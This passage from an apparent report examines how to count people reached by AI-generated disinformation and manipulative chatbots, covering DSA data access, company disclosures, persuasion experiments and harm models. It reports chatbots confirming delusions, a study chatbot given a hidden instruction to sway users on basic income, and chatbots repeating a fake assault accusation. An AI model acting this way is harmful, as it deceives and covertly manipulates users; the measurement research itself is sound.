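The mathematics of virtual IDs would work just as well for ordinary posts. The WFA designed Halo to measure content as well as advertising, although advertising has priority. But unpaid disinformation lacks the institutional arrangements needed to produce these counts.

In Halo, each platform uploads a description of the advertiser's campaigns, and the advertiser picks the ones to combine. Nobody has a comparable list of the posts that carry a fake video of a mayor resigning. The operation that made the video won't identify its own posts, and it doesn't know about copies that other people cropped or uploaded again. Software can match near-identical copies, but it has more trouble with a new version that an AI system generated from the same script with a different voice and background. A person would then have to decide whether to count it as the same item.

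Operators also use throwaway accounts, which post a few times and disappear. A researcher who finds the campaign a month later may be unable to see the posts or their view counts. A viewer's short-lived second account is hard to connect to a person, because the model is trained on the accounts that panellists declare.

An outsider with a complete list of posts would still lack the platforms' logs of who saw them. Advertisers can get the platforms to cooperate because they pay them, and the platforms have helped fund both Origin and Aquila, but no customer is asking how many different people saw a fake.

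Some exposure is never logged in a usable form. When Bilal forwards the video on WhatsApp, end-to-end encryption prevents the company from identifying the messages that contain it. When Chloe describes the video to her father over dinner, he hears the claim, but no platform records an impression. Even a perfectly deduplicated count across three public platforms misses both kinds of exposure, so it is a lower limit on the number of people reached by the claim, as opposed to the file. Private sharing may also send the video to people who had already seen it on a public platform, which increases frequency but not reach.

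### What the Digital Services Act makes available

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, gives outsiders access to some of the platforms' data. Every online platform except the smallest must publish its average number of monthly active users in the EU at least once every six months. Services with at least 45 million such users, about a tenth of the EU's population, are subject to the strictest rules, including those on data access for researchers.

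The law's count is close to a reach figure, since it covers everyone who used the service or saw its content at least once in the month. The recitals (its explanatory preamble) ask companies to count someone who uses both the website and the app only once, where possible. Companies may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking. The law doesn't require them to track individuals to improve the count, so the published number is partly a count of accounts and devices.

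It still gives an upper limit on how many people a fake can have reached on a platform in an average month. It also shows that adding up reach across platforms can be very misleading. In February 2023, Meta reported about 255 million monthly users in the EU for Facebook and 250 million for Instagram. The total, 505 million, exceeds the EU's population of about 450 million. If both figures counted people, at least 55 million people must have used both services, and the true overlap was certainly larger because the population includes infants.

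To get more detail, researchers can ask the largest platforms for public data, such as posts and view counts, in machine-readable form. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks, including harm to elections and civic debate. The European Commission's detailed rules for vetted access, which took effect on 29 October 2025, give individual users' histories of exposure to content as an example of what these researchers may request.

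Such histories would remove much of the guesswork in estimating reach on one platform. Suppose a platform with 50 million users in a country supplied exposure histories for one million randomly chosen accounts. A fake that reached 100,000 accounts would appear in about 2,000 of the histories, enough to estimate its reach to within about 4 or 5 percent and to see how often each account received it. A panel the size of the one in the 2016 study, which had 1,496 Twitter users, would include about three of the accounts reached.

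Getting the data has been slow. When the SIMODS team asked platforms for random samples of posts, only LinkedIn supplied one. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. The law's definition of an online platform excludes private messages but can include public channels in a messaging app.

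Vetted access also doesn't solve the problem of overlap. Researchers apply for one company's data at a time, and the companies have no common identifier for a person who uses more than one platform. Even with perfect samples from TikTok and Facebook, researchers would know only the reach on each platform, and the combined audience could be anywhere from the larger of the two figures to their sum.

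Volunteers can fill that gap, because EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of their own data. A researcher could ask the same few thousand people to request their TikTok and YouTube viewing histories and share them, then check each history for the fake. This would create a small single-source panel without virtual IDs, though it would miss anything the volunteers had deleted or watched while logged out.

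## Counting people exposed to manipulative or persuasive chatbots

Researchers can estimate the audience of a public post because many people see the same item and the platform usually displays a view count. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, and two people who ask the same question get different texts. Researchers therefore have no shared item to search for and no view count, and only the company holds the logs.

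*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which poisoned him, and he was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never established what ChatGPT had told him. According to the paper, AI companies offer researchers no interface for collecting such conversations. When people run an open model on their own computers, no company has a record of what it told them.

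Grok, the chatbot built into X, is a partial exception because it answers some questions in public posts. People who didn't ask the question can read these answers, so X's view counter should count their views as it does for other posts.

### Messages, conversations and users

Suppose a company uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to search a week of chats for manipulative replies, such as flattery that confirms a false belief. Four of the five people on its small platform use the chatbot.

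| | Conversations | Replies | Conversations with a manipulative reply | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 100 | 3 | 12 |
| Bilal | 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 20 | 200 | 4 | 13 |

The company could truthfully report that 6.5 percent of replies, 20 percent of conversations or 50 percent of users were affected. Only the share of users is a count of people. It is related to the share of conversations in the same way that reach is related to impressions:

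share of users affected = conversations per user × share of conversations affected ÷ affected conversations per affected user

Here that is 5 × 20% ÷ 2 = 50%.

Many users can encounter manipulation even when few conversations are manipulative. Suppose that 0.1 percent of conversations are manipulative and that each user has 50 conversations a year. If each conversation has the same independent chance of being manipulative, the share of users with at least one manipulative conversation is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9 percent. If the manipulative conversations are instead concentrated so that each affected user has ten, only 0.5 percent of users are affected. On a service with 100 million users, the same five million manipulative conversations would reach 4.9 million people if they were spread independently and 500,000 if they were concentrated.

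Bad conversations probably cluster among certain users, because some people discuss their relationships with a chatbot every night and others use it only to fix code. But the rate per conversation doesn't show how strongly they cluster. Companies should report the share of users affected as well as the share of conversations, for the same period and with the same definition, along with the average number of conversations per user. Anyone could then calculate the average number of bad conversations per affected user.

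Reporting users also requires a better classifier than reporting conversations does. Suppose the classifier catches every bad conversation in the example and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 2,000. About a third of the flagged conversations are then mistakes, which may be tolerable. But if each user has 50 conversations, about 2.5 percent of users will have a harmless conversation flagged. If only 0.5 percent of users are affected, five out of six flagged users are flagged by mistake. Counting only users with at least two flagged conversations would cut the share flagged by mistake to about 0.03 percent of users, but it would miss anyone who had a single bad conversation.

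### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of ChatGPT users and messages that show signs of a mental health crisis or of unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. The last column below uses an invented average of 28 messages per user per week, because the post doesn't give one.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Flagged messages per flagged user |
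|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | About 4 |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 6 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | Not comparable |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, so a reader who saw only the message rates would underestimate the number of people. The first row also suggests clustering. If the flagged messages were scattered at random, 0.01 percent of messages would involve 0.07 percent of users only if the average user sent about seven messages a week. Most estimates of clustering from these figures are crude because OpenAI gives the 0.01 percent to one significant digit, so the 4 in the last column could be anything from 2 to 6.

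The suicide row has no figure because OpenAI used two definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also warns that it has to tolerate some false positives to find rare cases, and that the categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the user shares by roughly 800 million weekly users. This gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. These are weekly figures, so the yearly total for possible psychosis or mania could range from about 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if different people did each week.

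These numbers measure users' distress, not whether ChatGPT manipulated them. Someone in a crisis may get a careful reply that sends them to a doctor. To count the people whom ChatGPT harmed or misled, OpenAI would have to report how many of these users got a bad reply. OpenAI says an update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent, but doesn't give the rate before or after. In tests, the new model met the standard in 92 percent of mental health conversations. The remaining 8 percent can't be applied to the 560,000, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being difficult.

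Message rates also leave out some cases of risk. OpenAI has since acknowledged that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation, and a classifier that reads one message at a time will miss them.

#### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring manipulation in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not their own, or act against their values.

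A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for harm in the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

The most common severe problem was reality distortion, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. This second figure also includes moderate cases, so dividing it by the first would not give the share of severe cases that did harm. Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actual harm as lower limits, because people who act on bad advice may not return to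 the chat to mention it.

More than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a moderate case rated severe would still pass. The first screening step also missed a little over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

Sharma and colleagues count conversations rather than people. For privacy reasons they could examine only single transcripts, which they list as a limitation. They calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Over a week, that would be about 532,000 people if nobody had more than one such conversation, or 76,000 if the same people had one every day.

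About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. This suggests that risky conversations are clustered, and that some users have many of them while many programmers have none. Conversation counts also don't reflect length, since a chat that continues for months still counts as one conversation. In one group of severe cases, users built up stories of persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges.

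Complaints would be a poor substitute for these data because the people affected may be unusually satisfied. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation.

#### Access for outsiders

Anthropic has since let three outside groups, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, analyse its usage data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, each group studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The company believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The researchers choose the questions, Claude answers them for each conversation, and the researchers receive totals instead of transcripts.

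The totals are again numbers of conversations. But according to Anthropic, the software drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, so it must be able to count the accounts in a group. Publishing that number beside the number of conversations would answer much of the question about reach.

Researchers without company data could ask volunteers for copies of their chat histories. If 0.5 percent of users had a manipulative conversation in a year, a random panel of 2,500 users would include about 12 of them. A volunteer panel could include fewer, because people with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them.

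No company appears to have published the share of its users who received manipulative replies.

### What persuasion experiments measure

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a conversation changes participants' views. One of the largest, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. The software then paired them at random with an AI system or a human for a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, and they rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

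Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the comparison chat. They had researched the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The result may not apply to ordinary chatbot use, because people who ask a chatbot for a recipe may not read several hundred words on immigration.

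Researchers arrange for every participant in such an experiment to talk to the persuader, so reach is 100 percent. The result is an effect per person and doesn't show how many people would choose to have the conversation. If 1 percent of a population did so and moved by 13 points, the population average would change by 0.13 points. If 20 percent did, it would change by 2.6 points.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from political science between *receiving* a message and *accepting* it. In the first experiment, a chatbot shifted views on immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, about the same as a three-minute video of a teacher (0.35). Including the cost of getting voters to engage, the researchers estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for ordinary campaigning.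 They still judged ordinary campaigning easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising slots but can't easily get more people to talk to a chatbot. Chatbots have improved since then, which affects whether people accept a message more directly than whether they receive it.

### A field experiment on both reach and effect

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both steps in the same people. They built a general-purpose chatbot service and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

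For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was told to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the topic was relevant. The other participants used the chatbot without the instruction, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

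Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of the first group's 92,308 conversations, but 60 percent of users had at least one of those conversations. The average user had 65 conversations, so if the mentions had been spread randomly across conversations, about 89 percent of users would have had at least one. They were instead concentrated among fewer users, who averaged about 3.7 such conversations each. Someone who knew only the 3.4 percent figure could not have told whether 60 percent or 10 percent of users were reached.

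Reach also depended on the design of the service. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share nearly doubled in three weeks. A company could spread a message the same way without changing its chatbot's instructions.

| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
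|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Limited reach roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of each exposure cut it by a further factor of about five. The instruction raised the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so if each of them had moved as far as those who had the open conversation, the average change would have been about 0.18 standard deviations. It was less than a fifth of that. The typical hidden attempt had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so counting both as one "exposed user" would treat very different amounts of exposure as equal.

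The 60 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the general public. Only about one in 1,100 of the people invited enrolled, and those who did knew they might encounter persuasive material and were paid for holding at least ten conversations a week. The subject, basic income, also helped because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. However, a company could train a model to persuade instead of relying on a short instruction, and could continue for years. It would risk losing users, since participants in the hidden persuasion group were more likely to find the service biased and less willing to keep using it.

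#### How many people discuss politics with a chatbot

Velez and colleagues argue that chatbots have few opportunities to persuade people politically because political conversations are rare. They cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, in which 0.51 percent were about elections or voting and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. In their own experiment, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74 percent) were about the midterm elections.

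Both figures are shares of conversations, so they don't show that few *people* discuss politics with a chatbot. The 1,501 political conversations took place among 3,160 participants who had about 64 conversations each. If those 1,501 had been spread at random, about 38 percent of participants would have had at least one. The true share is probably much lower, because people who follow politics are likely to raise it repeatedly. The researchers could calculate it from their logs, and it would be a better guide than the 0.74 percent to the number of voters a biased chatbot could reach in an election season.

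### When a chatbot repeats a fake

A chatbot can also spread someone else's falsehood without being instructed to persuade. One example is the fake video of 20 October 2026 that accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual assault. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), a fact check from the following day, reported that the man whose identity the video used denied being the person in it.

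Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Two chatbots, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, repeated the accusation. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, which cited pages that did not mention the matter.

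The same article reports that more than 850,000 "people" viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. That number is almost certainly a count of views, because X publishes no count of viewers and Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, gives an earlier total of more than 500,000 views. Shalev also reports that fifteen bots shared the video at once, so some of the views may not have come from people.

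Even an accurate count of the video's viewers would leave out people who read the accusation only in an AI answer. Gemini and Copilot wrote new text on their own services, so a reader in Houston could learn of the accusation without loading the post or having an X account. Suspending the account stopped the video's views, but it did not remove the answers people had already read or prevent new ones.

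The number of people who got the false answer is

people who asked × share of them who received an answer repeating the claim

and neither part is public. NewsGuard's test proves that the tools could repeat the claim, but a handful of test questions can't establish how often they did so for ordinary users. Many of those who asked had probably heard the accusation already, which is why they were asking. Suppose that 100,000 people asked, that half got a false answer, and that 80 percent of those had seen the video. The tools would have repeated the claim to 50,000 people but added only 10,000 to its reach. For the other 40,000, the answer was a further exposure, and perhaps a more convincing one, since it appeared to confirm what they had seen.

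Other tests in 2026 found that chatbots usually resist falsehoods. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, put false election claims to six chatbots, and all six consistently declined to endorse them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). In a test of foreign propaganda, the broadcaster NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. All the chatbots and Google's AI Overview corrected the false premise (NPR, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Across the whole NPR test, though, AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Because these summaries appear in ordinary web searches, their mistakes may reach people who never open a chatbot.

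These results are consistent with the Talarico case. The election myths and the monastery story had been around long enough for reliable sources to answer them, while few such sources existed on the morning after the Talarico video. Interest in a new scandal is also likely to peak in its first days, so an error rate from tests on old claims would underestimate how often chatbots are wrong when most people ask.

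Google and Microsoft could count the people who received the claim much more easily than Anthropic can count victims of manipulation, because the claim is specific. They would search their logs from 20 October onwards for answers that mention Talarico and the accusation, separate those that repeated it from those that debunked it, and count the accounts or browsers that received them. Neither company appears to have published such a count.

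## From the number of people reached to harm

Even an accurate count of the people who saw a fake doesn't measure how much harm it did. Whether an impression count overstates the harm depends on who sees the fake and how people respond to seeing it more than once.

Take harm to mean a change for the worse in what someone believes, does or suffers because of the content. Total harm is then a sum over people:

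total harm = *e*₁(*n*₁) + *e*₂(*n*₂) + *e*₃(*n*₃) + …

Here *n*₁ is the number of times person 1 saw the content, and *e*₁(*n*₁) is the effect of that many exposures on person 1. Someone who never saw it adds nothing to the sum.

### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose that everyone responds alike, so that a single function *e* describes them all. Suppose also that a repeat exposure never undoes the effect of the first and never adds more than the first did. The effect on a person with *n* exposures then lies between *e*(1) and *n* × *e*(1). Adding this up over everyone gives

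reach × *e*(1) ≤ total harm ≤ impressions × *e*(1)

An experiment that shows each participant a fake once measures *e*(1), the effect of a single viewing. Multiplying *e*(1) by the view count gives the most harm the fake could have done, and multiplying it by reach gives the least. A view count can therefore overstate harm by at most a factor of the average frequency, the number of views per person reached. When nearly everyone reached saw a video only once, the two estimates are close.

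The table shows two audiences that each produce 10 million impressions. In the first three rows, one unit of harm is the effect of a single exposure, and the last row counts the people affected.

| How the effect grows | 5 million people, twice each | 100,000 people, 100 times each |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first exposure counts (the floor) | 5 million | 100,000 |
| With the square root of the number of exposures | 7.1 million | 1 million |
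| Every exposure counts in full (the ceiling) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Nothing happens before the tenth exposure | 0 | 100,000 |

Under the square-root rule, someone who sees the fake 100 times is affected ten times as much as someone who sees it once. The larger audience suffers about seven times as much harm as the smaller one, although both account for the same number of views. Multiplying views by *e*(1) overstates the harm by a factor of 1.4 for the larger audience and 10 for the smaller.

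The last row breaks the rule that no repeat adds more than the first exposure. One exposure has no effect, so *e*(1), the floor and the ceiling are all zero, even though 100,000 people are affected. An experiment that showed people the fake only once would find no effect, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the fake was harmless however many views it had.

Average frequency can't replace the full distribution in this calculation. On the small platform described earlier, Ana saw the fake video of the mayor eight times, Bilal twice, and Chloe and Dev once each. The floor is 4 units and the ceiling is 12. The square-root rule gives 2.8 + 1.4 + 1 + 1 = 6.2 units. Giving all four people the average of three exposures would produce 6.9, because it moves some of Ana's later views, which add little, to people they would affect more. The error grows as exposures become more concentrated.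 In the 2016 Twitter panel, the most exposed 1 percent of respondents had 70 percent of the Russian exposures, but under a square-root rule they would account for only about a quarter of the total effect.

### What repetition does

Psychologists have tested the effect of repetition mostly with simple statements. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and later asked how true they seemed. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a statement more believable because it is familiar. Ratings rose logarithmically with repetition, with the largest increase at the second exposure and smaller increases after that. If harm grew as log₂(1 + *n*), which equals 1 for a single exposure, the harm to the two audiences in the table would be 7.9 million and about 670,000 units, close to the square-root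 figures.

These experiments support the floor and the ceiling for belief in simple claims. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cites a 2022 experiment in which repetition made even highly implausible statements seem truer, so implausibility does not appear to protect people. But people rarely have a stake in trivia, and rating a statement's truth is very different from voting or making a medical decision.

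Political attitudes may respond differently. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that even a fleeting effect may require sustained repetition. If so, the last row of the table is the better guide for political persuasion, and a fake that 5 million people saw twice would have less effect than one that 100,000 people saw constantly.

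The timing of exposures also matters, because effects on attitudes and beliefs tend to decay quickly. Suppose one exposure makes someone believe for a week that the mayor has resigned. Ten exposures in one afternoon produce one week of false belief, while ten exposures a week apart produce ten weeks. Multiplying the effect of one exposure by the number of impressions is accurate in the second case but overstates the total effect tenfold in the first. Public view counts don't distinguish between these cases.

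Generative AI makes it harder to say what counts as a repeat. In the Full Fact dataset, 30 of the 112 items promoted one of two stories about the British government, that it was introducing new fines and charges or that it was restricting personal freedoms. Many used a faked voice of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, in a nearly identical format. One announced fees for airport toilets and another a tax on Christmas decorations. A person who saw ten of these once each has a frequency of one for each item but ten for the underlying story. An item-by-item count would treat all ten as first exposures. A harm estimate based on that count would be accurate if each fake does separate damage, too high if the tenth only confirms what the viewer already believes about Starmer, and too low if it takes several fakes to change anyone's mind.

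### Who the viewers are

People differ in how they respond, so the floor and the ceiling are valid only if they use the right averages. For the floor, *e*(1) must be the average effect of a first exposure among the people actually reached. For the ceiling, the average must weight each person by their number of exposures. An experiment on a random sample of the public provides neither average.

Using the wrong average can put the true harm outside the limits. Suppose a fake reaches 100 people. Ten are receptive (likely to believe it) and see it 50 times each. The other 90 see it once and aren't affected. The first exposure causes 1 unit of harm to each receptive person, so the average across all 100 people is 0.1 units. Multiplying that by the 590 impressions gives a supposed ceiling of 59 units. But if harm to each receptive person grows with the square root of exposures, the total is 10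 × √50, or about 71 units. The impression-based estimate understates the harm, even though each repeat adds less than the one before.

Suppose the ten heavy viewers already believed the claim, so the fake can't change their minds, while the other 90 could be persuaded. The average effect of a first exposure is then 0.9 units and the ceiling is 531, but the harm is 90 units, so the impression count overstates the harm almost sixfold.

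The evidence suggests that impression counts overstate the effect on people's opinions. Budak and colleagues review several studies where most exposure to false or extreme content went to small groups who already held strong views. Around the 2016 US election, 1 percent of Twitter users received 80 percent of the exposures to links from dubious websites. In late 2020, 6.3 percent of YouTube users accounted for 79.8 percent of exposure to extremist channels, and viewers of those channels were more likely to have previously expressed racial resentment and hostile sexism. More videos could do little to change these viewers' opinions, although they could still encourage them to act.

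Reach has the same weakness as impressions, to a lesser degree, because it includes people who would never have believed the fake. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for this by combining Twitter data with surveys that asked people whether they believed particular news stories. They estimated, for 139 viral articles, how many users were both exposed and likely to believe what they saw. False stories reached people of varied political views, but the likely believers tended to be more ideologically extreme and to see the stories earlier than other users. A platform that limits the spread of a fake after a day or two therefore prevents many views, but relatively few by the people most likely to believe it.

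Estimating receptive reach requires one set of data on who saw the item and another on who believes it. A survey about an AI-generated video would also have to show people the video, which would spread it a little further and alert them that something may be wrong with it.

#### Harm from items that nobody flagged

A count of people who saw false content also leaves out people misled by accurate content. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They measured the effects of some links in experiments with 18,725 people, used machine learning to predict the effects of the others, and combined these effects with the number of views each link had on Facebook.

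Each view of a link that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced intentions to get vaccinated more than a view of an unflagged link did. But people saw few of the flagged links, and unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines, such as accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination, did an estimated 46 times as much damage in total. Even an accurate count of the people who saw flagged links would have missed nearly all of the estimated harm.

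The finding concerns links shared during the pandemic, so it doesn't justify applying the ratio of 46 to AI-generated videos in 2026. But the underlying problem remains, because a count limited to AI-generated items omits the genuine images with misleading captions that dominated Chrysidis and colleagues' data, and some of the most damaging posts may contain no false details.

### The dispute over how much misinformation matters

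In June 2024, *Nature* published two opposing articles in the same issue. Budak and colleagues argued that public debate exaggerates people's exposure to misinformation and its effects. *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2024) defended work against misinformation as valid and urgent at a time when the researchers doing it had come under political attack.

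Budak and colleagues list four ways in which published figures can mislead. They may omit the size of the audience or platform, omit the rest of what each person sees, use averages inflated by a few extreme users, or report engagement as if it were exposure. One of their examples is a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden that had more than 17 million views on social media, including hundreds of thousands on Facebook, according to the *New York Times*. In early 2023, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States had 776.3 million views in one quarter, just 0.04 percent of all views, which implies a total of about 1.9 trillion. They also note that the Russian posts behind Facebook's figure of 126 million people were an even smaller share of what Americans saw in their feeds.

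A small share of what people see is good evidence against mass persuasion, because competing messages weaken the effect of any one of them. It is weaker evidence against other harms. Someone who loses their savings to a fake investment advertisement loses the same amount however many other posts they saw that day. Budak and colleagues see the greatest risk in the small groups with the most exposure, and they ask platforms to report exposure for those groups as well as for the average user.

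Much of their evidence is also narrow. Most of the studies they review identify misinformation by website, using lists of untrustworthy sources, and have little data on what people see inside mobile apps. Such lists can overestimate exposure, because untrustworthy sites also publish accurate articles, or underestimate it, because they miss falsehoods elsewhere. The data come mainly from the United States and Western Europe between 2016 and 2021, before anyone could produce a convincing fake video in minutes. The second SIMODS study, which judged individual posts, found that about a quarter of TikTok views on its chosen topics went to false or misleading content in 2025. This figure and the older estimates can both be right, because SIMODS covered only contested topics, while the older studies often measured misinformation as a share of all news or all media use.

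In a fuller reply published in December 2024, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues argue that misinformation is not negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions", and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours. Allen and colleagues' results could support either side, depending on how misinformation is defined. Flagged falsehoods did little total damage, as Budak and colleagues would expect. The damage would be much larger under a broader definition that included accurate but misleading stories.

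Since then the argument has moved from how much misinformation people see to whether it changes what they do. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that nobody should ignore misinformation but doubt that it causes the behaviour people blame on it. In their view, mistrust and polarisation explain both why someone accepts a false claim about vaccines and why that person refuses a vaccine. If they are right, many people who saw a fake, believed it and acted accordingly would have acted the same way without it. The fake did not cause the harm from those actions, so even a perfect count of believers would overstate its harm.

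Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that misinformation can also worsen the social problems that make people believe it. They want estimates to include indirect effects. Suppose a fake about police officers leaves a viewer slightly less trusting of the police, which makes the next fake more persuasive. An experiment on the first fake would miss that increase in persuasiveness. The harm sum misses it too, because it adds up the effects of each item separately.

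People can also be harmed without believing a fake. In *Misinformation as strategy*, Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) describe a growing use of disinformation to create uncertainty and undermine trust in institutions, rather than to persuade people of a particular claim. Someone who sees a hundred AI-generated videos, recognises them all as fake and then stops trusting genuine footage has been harmed, but would not appear in any count of receptive viewers.

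Exaggerated counts can also cause harm. Budak and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans estimated that 65 percent of the news they saw on social media was misinformation. In *Negative downstream effects of alarmist disinformation discourse* (2024), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that alarming messages about disinformation lowered people's satisfaction with democracy. A headline that reports 11 million views as 11 million victims may therefore do some harm to readers who never saw the fake.

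### Which of 112 fakes could do harm

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, an October 2026 study by researchers from the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, judged the harm of 112 items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. For each item, the researchers asked whether it gave a substantially false picture, whether acting on it could have serious consequences, whether enough people believed it, and whether the believers had the ability and motivation to act. If the answer to any question was no, they did not assess the item further.

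| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Acting on the claim would have no serious consequences | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| Believers lacked the ability or motivation to act | 6 |
| **Little or no potential for specific harm** | **66** |
| **Substantive potential for specific harm** | **46** |

An AI-generated image of Nicolás Maduro in American custody was only narrowly inaccurate, because US forces had detained the Venezuelan president. Pictures of the former prime minister Rishi Sunak in a hospital bed were entirely false, but he was secure in his seat and no election was due, so they were unlikely to do serious harm. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views, but the vast majority of commenters recognised it as fake. Many people believed a video of Hurricane Melissa, but most of them lived far from Jamaica, where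 the storm hit, so they could do nothing dangerous as a result.

The study gives little support for using view counts as a measure of harm. Over half of the 22 items with at least a million views had little or no potential for harm, compared with 59 percent of all items. The study doesn't give the exact number for the 22, but the popular items seem to have been about as likely to be harmless as the rest. The 46 potentially harmful items included a fake image of men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which had more than 1.7 million views after Elon Musk shared it, and an image of police officers kneeling before a group of Muslims, which had about 160,000.

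These judgments are about potential harm, and the researchers say that proving actual effects would take further work. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, so the 41 percent with potential for harm is not an estimate for AI-generated content in general. The judgment on whether enough people believed a claim relied on audience responses, and people who comment may differ from those who watch silently. Budak and colleagues note that people choose what to engage with in public partly based on how others will see them. A viewer fooled by the cruise ship video may have kept quiet after reading fifty comments mocking it.

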